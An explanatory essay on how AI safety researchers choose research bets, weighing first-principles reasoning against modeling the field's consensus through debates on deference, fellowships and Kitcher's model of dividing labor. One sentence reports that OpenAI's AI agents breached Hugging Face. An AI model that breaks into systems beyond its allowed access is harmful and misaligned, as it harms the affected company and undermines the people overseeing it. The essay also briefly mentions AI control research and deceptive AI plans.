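# Reasoning from first principles versus modeling consensus in AI safety strategy

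## What the two strategies are

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers did not intend. "The field" here means the researchers, organizations and funders working on this. Nobody knows which lines of research will succeed, so each person who joins the field and each donor who funds it makes a "research bet" by committing time or money to an approach that might not work.

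The easiest way to choose a bet is to defer, which means adopting someone else's view instead of keeping or forming one's own. A student who takes up a topic because a respected researcher calls it important is deferring, and so is a donor who copies a larger donor. People often defer to doctors and plumbers, usually with good results. In AI safety, where the experts disagree and may all be wrong, there are two alternatives to deference.

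Someone using the first-principles strategy chooses what to work on by analyzing the problem independently of the field's opinion. They ask what could go wrong with advanced AI, how it would happen, and what would have to be true for a piece of research to prevent it. Someone using the consensus-modeling strategy studies what the field believes and funds, then works on what it appears to miss.

People who reason from first principles use evidence about the problem itself, while people who model consensus use evidence about the field. Suppose two hundred people work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Someone who defers to the field will count that as a reason to join them. Someone who models consensus will count it as a reason to work on something else, since the next person will probably add less than the early ones did. Someone reasoning from first principles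 will judge whether interpretability would help without considering how many people work on it.

One person can use both strategies by working out which approaches might succeed and then checking which of those have too few people working on them. Consensus-modeling needs some help from first-principles reasoning, because knowing that few people work on an approach doesn't establish whether anyone should. People modeling the consensus must judge that for themselves or defer to someone else again.

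### The field

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems and employ their own safety researchers. Nonprofits also do safety research. One is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a few rich individuals and employees of the AI companies also fund safety work, and *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists all of them as exposed to a fall in AI valuations. Because there are so few large donors, the opinions of a handful of people can influence much of the work.

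Some university groups study the same problems. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, short programs in which they do a project under an experienced mentor. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 alumni, includes over 200 from MATS, one of the largest programs, and 11 from the policy institute IAPS. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its fellowship since early 2025.

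Much of the debate happens on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, public websites where researchers post plans and unfinished ideas, sometimes under usernames, and readers criticize them in the comments. Consensus in this field can mean what people say they believe or where staff and money go, and the two may differ. AE Studio is a software consultancy with a research team working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). It claims that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before human-level AI arrives, and that talent and funding "concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas". AE Studio markets itself as the alternative to those agendas, so it has an interest in making these claims. But they could both be true, so anyone modeling consensus has to track beliefs separately from staffing and funding.

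### What a person thinks and what a person does

Experienced people in the field often tell newcomers to form an inside view. In this community the phrase means a view whose supporting reasons the holder understands and could reconstruct. (Forecasters use it differently. For them an inside view is a judgement from the details of one case, and the outside view is a look at how often such things have happened before.)

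Reasoning from first principles is a matter of degree, because everyone relies on other people's judgment at some point. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of slides for newcomers, caricatures the two extremes: the person who understands every step of an argument from first principles, and the person who believes AI safety matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, says so. Even a guess about when human-level AI will arrive draws on economics, hardware, international relations and more, and no one masters all of that. The slides instead recommend "zooming in", or breaking a claim into the sub-claims it rests on. For example, the claim that work on reducing the risk is valuable assumes that human-level AI will come within some period, that by default it would want things dangerous to people, that it would succeed in getting them, and that something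 done today can make this less likely. Each of these can be broken down further, and at some depth the person stops and trusts somebody.

An independent impression is what a person would believe before giving any weight to others' opinions. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold the view. Unlike an inside view, it can be just a hunch. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after giving others' opinions due weight. The forum's wiki entry *Independent impression* says that Yudkowsky proposed the term "independent impression" in a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, after a reader complained that no accepted word existed. The economist Robin Hanson later pointed out that it can be hard to tell a person's own impression from a borrowed belief, as when one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers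 doing so long ago. The line is blurry, though in most cases people can tell roughly which side they are on.

Gregory Lewis illustrates the distinction with numbers in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Someone might put a claim's probability at 0.8 on their own assessment, but at 0.6 after accounting for what their peers think. Lewis holds that the 0.8 is usually the more useful figure to publish. If everyone publishes figures already adjusted toward everyone else's, a listener will count the same evidence many times. At worst, this leads to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and so add no new evidence.

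The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a person who judges that something is true, learns that most experts disagree, and concludes that the experts are probably right, even though the original reasoning still seems sound. In the paper's terms, this person remains "inclined" toward the claim. One of the paper's arguments is that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

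A person can think the majority is probably right and still work on a minority approach, because the choice also depends on how much one more person would help. Suppose a researcher gives approach A a 60 percent chance of being what is needed and approach B a 10 percent chance. Several hundred people work on A, so if A is right, one more person raises the chance of finishing in time by 0.1 percentage points. Only three people work on B, so if B is right, one more raises it by 2 points. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 points for joining A and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points for joining B. The researcher should therefore join B, despite believing that A is six times as likely to be right. If the chance for B were below 3 percent, joining A would be better.

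People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about how often it favors the minority. In the comments on *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) allows that one or two people might take up an unlikely idea to "decorrelate their bets" from everyone else's, but thinks most people should leave it alone. A commenter on *Independent impressions*, a forum post about these terms, gives a practical reason to follow one's own impression, which is that people work harder on something when its path to success makes sense to them.

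### Overlooked or rejected

A neglected approach is a line of research that gets little work compared with its plausible value. Whether ten people are too many or far too few to work on an idea therefore depends on how promising it is.

An approach can lack researchers because the field overlooked it or because the field considered and rejected it. A blind spot is something valuable that the field has overlooked. The commenter on *Independent impressions* had this distinction in mind when discussing whether to worry about a dystopia from which humanity could not recover. Others might be unconcerned because they know a persuasive argument that one has not heard, or they might never have thought much about it because the worry is unfashionable. Their lack of interest is evidence against the idea in the first case but almost none in the second.

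The two cases look the same from outside, and it can be hard to look up which one applies. johnswentworth argues that close analogues give people a great deal of evidence about how proposals will fare, but that this evidence is less "legible" than a formal experiment and so harder to explain. If that is right, a newcomer may find no paper on why an idea was dropped, even though several people could give the reason in conversation.

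Rejections can also be wrong. Under the same post, a reader worried that people abandon ideas for not being guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is. The reply was that surprises are certain in a new domain, so a plan that breaks at the first surprise will break in practice. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, answered that the community dismisses ideas too quickly and often for bad reasons. Radford Neal suggested that the field may most need someone who spots the flaw in a standard dismissal, and that this person is more likely to spot it when reading the dismissal in a paper than when hearing it from a mentor.

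It also matters who rejected an idea, because one part of the field may be funding what another part considers a beginner's mistake. The post's list of bad ideas includes training one AI to point out problems in another AI's plan. A commenter posting as evhub replied that such proposals are reasonable directions, but that each is a whole research topic and not yet a solution. Anthropic's fellowship now has mentors in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle to check, often with help from other AI systems.

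### Choosing a first project in 2026

Suppose a software engineer with some machine-learning experience wants to begin a first safety project in late 2026. The engineer has little time to choose. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide to funded programs that take outsiders, application windows are short and many winter cohorts had already closed by October.

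If she defers to others' judgment, she can start work soon. Pivotal's call for fellowship applicants, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, lists mentors with their topics. They include Stefan Heimersheim of FAR AI for mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings, and Tyler Tracy of Redwood for tests of AI control, meaning safeguards meant to hold even against an uncooperative model. She can also apply to Anthropic, whose fellows investigate the company's priority questions. Over 65 percent of them have published work from their fellowship. On either path, she needs to know little beyond whom to trust, and she gets supervision.

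A newcomer who defers to others may trust the wrong person, or rely on an opinion that the right person has since abandoned. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward solving particular problems directly, with empirical feedback on progress. A newcomer who had adopted the earlier goal from the team's older writing would be deferring to people who no longer held that view.

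A researcher who works from first principles might spend some weeks writing out an argument. She reasons that companies will hand AI systems more work than people can check, so a flawed or deceptive plan could slip through. People are too slow to check the plans, so she will train a second AI to look for problems in the first one's output. Each step is sensible, and the resulting idea is on johnswentworth's list. He guesses that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". People with similar training tend to reach the same conclusions even when they reason separately, so they risk correlated failure, in which many projects fail together because they rest on the same assumption.

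From what he calls very limited data, his impression is that newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, and that they get there faster by looking for holes in their own plans, preferably with peers who argue back. This method therefore requires knowledge of the problem, time, and critics. Without critics, nobody will point out a false step, and a single one can invalidate the whole chain of reasoning.

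To model the consensus, the engineer could follow Pranjal Garg's example. In December 2026 Garg, who had been applying for AI safety positions mostly without success, published *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. It collected projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each by theme, to see where the field was investing in new researchers. The engineer could compare this with an entry in the Shallow Review, a catalogue of research agendas with staffing estimates. The entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, puts AE Studio's program at the equivalent of 15 full-time people. She would then look for a theme with few projects and ask people who know the area why it has so few.

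Her map will also have flaws. Fellowship listings leave out companies' unpublished work, and other newcomers reading the same map may rush to the same gap. A theme may also have few projects because it deserves few. Counting projects can reveal a neglected theme but not an idea nobody has had, because the table can include only themes that somebody has already named. To find a new idea, she would have to go back to the problem itself or bring something in from another discipline.

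### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Nobody appears to have compared these methods directly, so the evidence is indirect. A direct comparison would require assigning newcomers to each method at random and waiting years to learn whose research mattered.

Arguments about deference concern when another person's opinion should change one's own, not how often researchers are in that position. Researchers can use a formal model to work out how a group should divide itself among approaches, but the answer is only as good as the assumptions about how extra workers help. Donors can use portfolio theory, which economists developed for financial investments, to calculate what they gain by spreading money across bets that fail separately or together, once they have supplied the odds.

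Psychologists can measure results directly in experiments and forecasting tournaments by letting some people see each other's answers, keeping others apart, and scoring both groups. But this requires questions with known answers, which many of the most important questions in AI safety do not have yet. Surveys show what researchers believe and what they think their colleagues believe, which matters because a consensus-modeler who misjudges the field will try to fill gaps that do not exist. Counts of papers and staff show where effort goes but not why. Historians of particular research bets can explain why, but people write more often about unpopular ideas that succeeded than about the many that were rightly ignored. Programs that search for overlooked ideas are the closest thing to a practical test of consensus-modeling, provided someone other than the program's staff judges what they found.

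## Arguments for and against deferring to the field

Both strategies take effort that people could save by deferring. Whether the effort is worth it depends on what goes wrong when people defer, and on whether those who think for themselves do any better.

### What a borrowed opinion lacks

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who has mentored many newcomers to the field, listed the harms of deference in *Dangers of deference* (2022). One of his main complaints is that a borrowed opinion comes without the reasoning that produced it. The borrower therefore can't act on it well or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives.

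A student might believe that interpretability is promising because her supervisor does. If another lab then reports that a popular interpretability method gives misleading results on large models, the supervisor knows whether his hopes depended on that method, but the student doesn't, so she can't tell whether to drop the topic, change methods or carry on. She will have the same trouble with smaller choices, such as which experiment to run next.

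People who expect to defer anyway also gain little from finding things out, and Benson-Tilsen thinks they sense this and stop looking. They may copy a belief that the person they respect doesn't hold, because they often infer it from that person's actions, which may have other motives, including public relations. When people choose whom to trust by looking at whom others trust, a few individuals gain influence whether or not they deserve it, which creates an opening for hype and fraud. People who defer to each other also risk information cascades and will leave many worthwhile options unexplored.

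Benson-Tilsen describes how these harms could arise but gives no cases, so readers can't judge how common they are. They probably matter more in some jobs than others. A commenter argued that people who want to do original research should be especially wary of deferring on the topics they specialize in. If a trusted colleague is confident of something surprising, the commenter said, these researchers should accept that it is worth investigating and then judge it for themselves. Another commenter thought that relying on others saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they rely on mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. That condition is hard to apply in AI safety, where many of the people newcomers look up to became known for views that most AI researchers dismissed.

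### Yudkowsky and the founder effect

In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen gave an example from his own career. In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When asked why, he would explain that a better decision theory would show what kinds of agents are possible, which would help people find ways to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew math. He still considers his original explanation true and useful, but it hid how he had come to the topic.

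Benson-Tilsen thinks Yudkowsky's influence led the people who followed him into the field to put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He calls this a founder effect, a term biologists use when a small founding group's genes have a lasting influence on a later population. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject and doesn't blame him alone, but also blames the many people who neglected the same option because they were all deferring.

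The evidence for this is thin. Nobody knows whether a public campaign would have worked in 2010 or 2016, when AI was far weaker and few people had heard of the risk. The answer Benson-Tilsen wishes he had given also contains a rival explanation, which is that people who know math may prefer mathematical work no matter who recommends it. If so, they might have neglected persuasion even if each had thought independently.

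In the first comment on the post, Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected that Yudkowsky had made several strategic mistakes that seemed obvious even at the time. In Wei Dai's view, Yudkowsky aimed for a technological victory without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too. He thought a small team could win the race while also doing the work of making its AI safe. He overestimated how fast people would solve the underlying problems, including decision theory, which Wei Dai considered far from solved in 2025. He wrote very confidently and did not discourage readers from deferring to him. He also focused on a takeover by misaligned AI at the expense of many other dangers. Wei Dai had argued against these positions when Yudkowsky held them, and offered to look up the old posts.

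Wei Dai concluded that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question would take at least a career, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. Wei Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky was also young when he did much of his strategic thinking, and that later arrivals had his writing to build on. Wei Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky might have been good at explaining the strategic background but less good at choosing a strategy, and that readers failed to separate the two. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people had deferred too much, but he considered the quality of Yudkowsky's explanations strong evidence of strategic skill.

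The old posts would prove that somebody saw the errors, but not that a newcomer could have known to side with Wei Dai. A newcomer who read both authors would have had to judge between them on a handful of specific points, which is far less work than becoming an expert on everything but more than most people do before adopting a respected person's plan.

### Reasons to defer

Benson-Tilsen accepts the most familiar argument for deference, which is that nobody can become an expert on most of the questions they care about. Other people have already thought about many of those questions for years.

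How much to defer should depend on how much a person knows. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, compares a driver who has never looked under the hood with a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours on cars. The driver should trust the mechanic, while the hobbyist may know more than the mechanic about a rare engine part. Joey then imagines Sally, an experienced member of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people trying to do the most good they can, which overlaps heavily with the AI safety field. Sally knows of unusual projects that few others have noticed. She spends several dozen hours investigating a couple of them, then gives her money to the movement's general funds because their managers know more than she does. Joey considers this a loss, because the managers may never hear about those projects.

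In the comments, Stefan Schubert argued that effective altruists more often defer too little. In his view, people considering an action should generally give others' beliefs about its effects the same weight as their own, and most people give them far less. He thinks critics of a long-standing practice should usually suspect that they have missed something, since smart people have probably considered the matter at length. He admits that he can't demonstrate a case of too little deference, because he would have to show that someone's independent choice was worse than the consensus choice, which is what people disagree about.

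Joey replied that hours of thought are weaker evidence than they seem, because an institute may hire people who already share its assumptions, and outsiders often overestimate how carefully anyone has studied a topic. Joey also named two ventures that experienced people had advised against but that seemed to have turned out "insanely" valuable. One was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed five months after Joey's June 2022 reply in one of the largest financial frauds in American history. The experienced people may have advised against it for the wrong reasons, but the example now supports Schubert.

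Two equally reliable people who disagree shouldn't always average their estimates. A commenter posting as Emrik described a case like the following, given here with round numbers. Two people both start by giving a claim a 10 percent chance. She finds evidence that brings her to 80 percent, and he finds separate evidence that brings him to 50 percent. Averaging would lower her estimate to 65 percent. But his evidence moved him from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds, which is a ninefold increase. Applying the same increase to her odds of 4 to 1 gives 36 to 1, or about 97 percent, so she should become more confident even though he is less confident than she is. This works only if they started with the same estimate and found different evidence. In a field where most people have read the same few authors, the evidence often overlaps, and the calculation then counts the shared evidence twice.

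"Defer to the experts" also leaves open who the experts are. A forecasting website, the head of an AI company, Yudkowsky and a typical machine-learning professor may give very different answers about when AGI will arrive. Choosing which of them to defer to requires a judgment about what counts as expertise. That judgment is easier in a subject like algebraic geometry, where experts find out when their proofs fail, than in AI safety, where they may not learn for many years whether they were right.

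### Accuracy is only one reason to form a view

Newcomers who are told to form an inside view sometimes think they must settle every question alone before starting work. One researcher, who later studied interpretability at Anthropic, found this so stressful that he almost gave up on the field. He distinguishes four reasons for forming an inside view but doubts the most obvious one, that people who think for themselves will be more accurate. He thinks it isn't hard to find several people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and to average their opinions.

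Another reason is that the group benefits, since a newcomer who is less accurate than the experts will make different errors and may notice a hole in a popular argument. He considers this a real benefit but wouldn't spend more than 5 percent of his effort on it. He cares more about motivation, since it is hard to work on something one doesn't believe in, and about the quality of the research. Researchers make many small decisions, and they make them better if they understand what is going on and why the work matters. A newcomer can get all of these benefits while being less accurate than the experts.

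His own example shows how different choosing a project can be from deciding what is true. Imagine ten good researchers with ten incompatible beliefs. The all-things-considered view is that each has a 10 percent chance of being right. A newcomer who divided a career equally among the ten would get little done, so it is better to pick one researcher at random, absorb that person's way of thinking and work as if it were correct. If many newcomers did this, they would also spread themselves evenly across the ten approaches. In practice, people pick whoever is famous or has a vacancy, so most of the field ends up working on a few approaches.

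Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, suggests the less demanding exercise of mapping the steps one takes on faith. He borrows the idea from proof assistants such as Lean, which check mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry" there, and Lean will treat the step as proved while it checks the rest. Someone could likewise write out their argument for working on AI safety and mark each gap with a note such as "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so". They can keep believing the claim while knowing what kind of news should change their mind.

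Shlegeris needed this exercise himself. He was first persuaded by a short argument that superintelligence would be a big deal and that nobody knew what goal to give it. He realized only later that the argument didn't address the objections that AI might gain power gradually, that another dangerous technology might arrive first, or that safety research might be impossible until people know how AGI will work. He thinks these objections have good answers, but he hadn't known that he needed them. He once asked a safety researcher how a project would help align powerful AI if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

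Shlegeris also wrote that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this fails wherever the whole community is wrong, because long-standing members will be more wrong and nobody will notice an error everyone shares. A commenter wondered whether the movement should accept that risk, as a startup does. Ngo answered that a startup with a bad idea goes bankrupt, whereas a movement that is wrong about how to do good may keep attracting money and people.

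Publishing the maps could help with this problem. A reader who saw that forty researchers had written the same name beside the same step would know that their projects could all fail together. Someone modeling the consensus would learn more from that than from knowing that forty people agree.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded that year with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

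He based this on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using some new insights and very little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite itself and soon transform the world. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and AI progress has since depended on large amounts of both.

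Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a complete survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He hadn't fully read some of the works he was criticizing. After the discussion, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer, because he never weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. But he stood by the claim that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. When one critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a dumb high-school essay, Garfinkel answered that few people of high-school age start an organization and devote years to it because they expect a new technology to kill everyone.

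Ngo objected that most people with fewer failed predictions have never made a big claim. He argued that having important ideas in a new subject means making some bad predictions, and that people should defer mainly about which ideas to take seriously, not about exact probabilities. He also pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without being unusually good at estimating risks. The community's shift is also weaker evidence if people were deferring, as Benson-Tilsen says they were.

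Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that the probabilities matter a great deal for decisions made now. He had heard secondhand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99 percent. At that probability, work to stop an engineered pandemic from destroying humanity matters in only one in 10,000 futures, because AI kills everyone in the rest. Someone who puts the chance below 50 percent would discount the same work by less than half.

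Ngo replied that it makes no sense to take one number from a person's worldview and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that money could do little to reduce the risk from AI, which counts against moving money there. Ngo then offered his own calculation for a project that succeeds only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right. In it, Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90 percent chance and everyone else gives them 10 percent. A donor could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and give the result 30 percent of the weight. The combined chance is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205, about double the 0.10 the donor would get by ignoring Yudkowsky. Ngo considers a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in funding alignment research. Shah thought this was a crazy way to estimate value, because by that method no project could ever look many times better than its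 critics believe.

Ngo and Shah came closer to agreement when Ngo proposed working out what each worldview would have people do and dividing resources among those plans. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but noted that the shares still matter. A donor who cuts one worldview's share from 50 to 30 percent moves a fifth of the budget. For research bets, this approach seems better than either adopting or dismissing the estimates of a thinker like Yudkowsky. The field can put some people on the work his arguments support, even if most of its members think he is far too confident.

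### Deferring to one's own group

Members of the field often trust each other more than they trust outsiders because outsiders haven't studied the arguments. A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 shows why that reason is not enough. If two people start from the same probabilities, both update rationally and both know all this about each other, they cannot knowingly disagree. Each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and keep adjusting their own until they agreed, without having to learn everything the other knows.

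Mark Zuckerberg has spent far less time on AI risk than Yudkowsky, but he knows that Yudkowsky is alarmed and remains unconvinced. Unless Zuckerberg is irrational or started from worse assumptions, his doubt is some evidence that the alarm is unwarranted. Similarly, Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than anyone, yet people of other faiths don't feel bound to defer to them.

Insiders do have one advantage, since they may know how their group came to its unusual beliefs. An insider should move toward the group's view if members began with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, but toward everyone else's view if members held the unusual opinion from the start, perhaps because only people who already leaned that way joined.

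A small model shows how much it can matter to know what someone used to believe. Half of a population starts out giving a claim a 1 in 3 chance, and the other half gives it 1 in 2. One person does research that has a 10 percent chance of justifying raising the claim's probability by 1/6, a 10 percent chance of justifying lowering it by the same amount, and an 80 percent chance of revealing nothing. The researcher then announces a probability of 1 in 2. An onlooker can't tell whether the researcher started at 1 in 3 and found evidence for the claim or started at 1 in 2 and found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. The onlooker should therefore raise their own estimate by only 1/9 × 1/6, or about 2 percentage points. A friend who remembers that the researcher started at 1 in 3 should raise theirs by the full 1/6, or about 17 points.

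But members of almost any group believe they reasoned their way to its views. To use this rule honestly, people in AI safety would have to find out how many of their colleagues changed their minds after studying the problem, and how many joined the field because they already agreed.

Someone who has decided how much to trust each side can still combine their opinions incorrectly. Suppose a researcher thinks a new plan has a 90 percent chance of working and that success would be worth $1,000, while the experts say 10 percent and $100. If she trusts both views equally and averages each number, she gets a 50 percent chance of $550, or an expected value of $275. But if she is right, the plan is both more likely to work and more valuable, so she should calculate the expected value under each view separately. It is $900 under hers and $10 under theirs, for an average of $455. The example shows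 that people should average expected values instead of averaging probabilities and payoffs separately. Some people conclude from such cases that all-things-considered probabilities are a bad guide to action, but the arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion.

### Fellows and their mentors

The arguments so far reveal little about how much newcomers defer. Some informal evidence comes from a person who spoke one-on-one with roughly 75 fellows at ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal and wrote about the conversations in 2026. The writer believes that a large fraction of fellows can't explain from scratch how AI might cause a catastrophe, or predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question.

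The proposed explanation is that fellowships reward other things. They last 8 to 12 weeks, which is barely enough for a project. Mentors usually have their own research agendas, so a fellow who spends three weeks questioning the agenda seems like a bad mentee. Employers can evaluate a finished paper more easily than a deeper understanding of the problem. And fellows who feel confused tend to hide it, because at a selective program it feels like admitting they don't belong.

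These explanations are plausible, but the conversations can't show how common the problem is. Most of the fellows worked on AI governance, and the author's impressions of technical researchers are vaguer. The conversations mixed career advice with research feedback and small talk, and nobody asked every fellow the same questions or counted the answers. The author also admits to fitting the description and projecting somewhat. Nobody checked whether the fellows who deferred did worse research. Many researchers develop their best intuitions by doing projects, so a fellow who can't explain the danger in week ten may be able to after two years of work.

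*How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) had already responded to a similar concern, that scholars (as MATS calls its fellows) would defer to their mentors and lower the quality of thinking in the field. MATS tells them to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without automatically adopting the conclusions. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar must submit a plan that describes the danger they are addressing and how the research would reduce it. Seminars include speakers who disagree with one another, and scholars spend much more time with their peers than with their mentors. Several have changed mentors when their interests diverged.

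A program that discouraged deference altogether could easily do worse. Its novices would learn mainly from other novices and probably repeat mistakes experienced people already recognize, including those on johnswentworth's list. But Kidd, who was defending his own program, describes what MATS asks of its scholars, not how they respond. A scholar can copy a mentor's reasoning into the required plan without examining it. A better test would be to ask scholars where they think their mentors are wrong.

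Whether fellows work on their own ideas or their mentors' matters to people who model the consensus by counting projects. If most work on their mentors' ideas, twenty projects on one theme in a collection like Garg's may reflect the judgment of three or four mentors. The count would still be a fair measure of effort, but a poor measure of how many people had thought about the theme and found it promising.

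### Saying when one defers

Benson-Tilsen proposes that people keep deferring when they need to but say so openly. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, which followed his post on the problem, he recommends naming the person one is relying on and saying what would make one stop trusting them. Like Gregory Lewis, he also wants people to share the probability they held before adjusting for others' opinions. He thinks that if a critic demands a defense of a borrowed belief, it should be respectable to answer that someone else has studied the question and that the critic should debate that person.

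His reason is that arguing with a vague consensus is unproductive. He believes most people working to reduce AI risk assume AGI is less than a decade away. In late 2025, he thought they were somewhat overconfident and agreed less than they appeared to. If they said they believed it because of Alice or Bob, he could respond to Alice's or Bob's reasons, and others could check whether Alice still holds the view.

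In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) summarizes conversations from a conference in Oxford, where several people told her that she needed to hold views in order to update them. Newcomers could start with a borrowed view right away, provided they remember where it came from.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, suggested in a comment on Joey's post that effective altruists may not defer more than law students or other groups, and may just be more likely to admit it. He still thought they should defer less on average. Another commenter replied that a community that announces its deference will seem more trustworthy than others, but won't necessarily be more accurate and can still defer far too much.

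Benson-Tilsen goes too far when he writes that people could have avoided the correlated failure around Yudkowsky just by saying that they were deferring. If fifty people had said they worked on decision theory because of Yudkowsky, everyone would have known to count them as one opinion, but all fifty would still have been working on decision theory. The openness would have helped only if it had led someone to notice what was being neglected and work on that, which is what a person modeling the consensus tries to do.

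People also can't declare deference they don't notice. Benson-Tilsen has watched many workshop participants go from one established expert to the next, asking what is important and what they should work on. He never found a way to make them see that they were copying a consensus.

He can report this and why he chose decision theory, although he is reconstructing his motives nine years later. He can't know why his colleagues chose it. Shlegeris remembers the students in his Stanford group in 2015 as more skeptical than those he met in 2020, but he isn't sure the change was real. People who trusted a good mentor and went on to do useful work have little reason to write about it, so complaints about deference would be common even if it usually served people well. To find out whether deference does serve people well, someone would have to record what newcomers believe before they meet a mentor,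 track which beliefs change and why, and judge the research they produce years later.

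## Formal models of how researchers should divide themselves among approaches

Even if everyone in a field has read the same evidence and agrees about which approach looks best, they shouldn't necessarily all work on it. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with models of simplified, imaginary groups of researchers, whose chances of success they can calculate or simulate. People who reason from first principles and people who model consensus can both use these models to see what happens when a hundred people follow a rule that seems sensible for one, though not to learn which approach to AI safety will work.

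### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess at structures and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone would have better odds with crystallography, so everyone uses it. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

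The chemists all judged the odds correctly, but they failed because each of them chose the better method for one person, and nobody considered how to divide the whole group. Kitcher imagines a ruler who agrees with the chemists about the odds but can assign them to methods. The ruler would often assign some of them to the worse method as a hedge. Without a ruler, Kitcher argues, a chemist has a reason to take the worse method only if she considers what her colleagues are doing.

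To find out how many people the ruler should send, Kitcher gives each method a "return function", which is the chance that it will succeed when n people work on it. In the simplest version, that chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first person adds the most, and each later person adds less. Kitcher also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which simplifies the algebra without changing the general conclusions. With N people available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

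n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The ruler should therefore start from an even split and shift some people toward the better method. The shift should be larger when that method is much more promising, or when each extra person helps so little that many can join before additional people start to help less. If the shift is half the group or more, everyone should work on the better method.

### One hundred researchers and two approaches

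Suppose 100 researchers must choose between approaches A and B. There is a 60 percent chance that A can work, a 30 percent chance that B can, and a 10 percent chance that neither can. If an approach can work, n researchers will make it succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/30). Thirty researchers would therefore have about a 63 percent chance of success on a workable approach, and 60 would have about an 86 percent chance.

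Their chance of success is 0.6 × 0.964, or about 58 percent, if all 100 join A, and 0.3 × 0.964, or about 29 percent, if they all join B. Kitcher's formula gives 50 + 15 × ln 2, or about 60, people on A and the other 40 on B. Their chance is then 0.6 × 0.865 + 0.3 × 0.736, or about 74 percent.

| People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 58% |
| 80 | 20 | 70% |
| 60 | 40 | 74% |
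| 40 | 60 | 70% |
| 20 | 80 | 57% |
| 0 | 100 | 29% |

The split helps because the last people to join A add little. The 100th person on A raises the chance of success by 0.07 percentage points, while the first person on B would raise it by almost a full point. With the group split 60 and 40, one more person would add about the same on either side, so moving anyone would not help.

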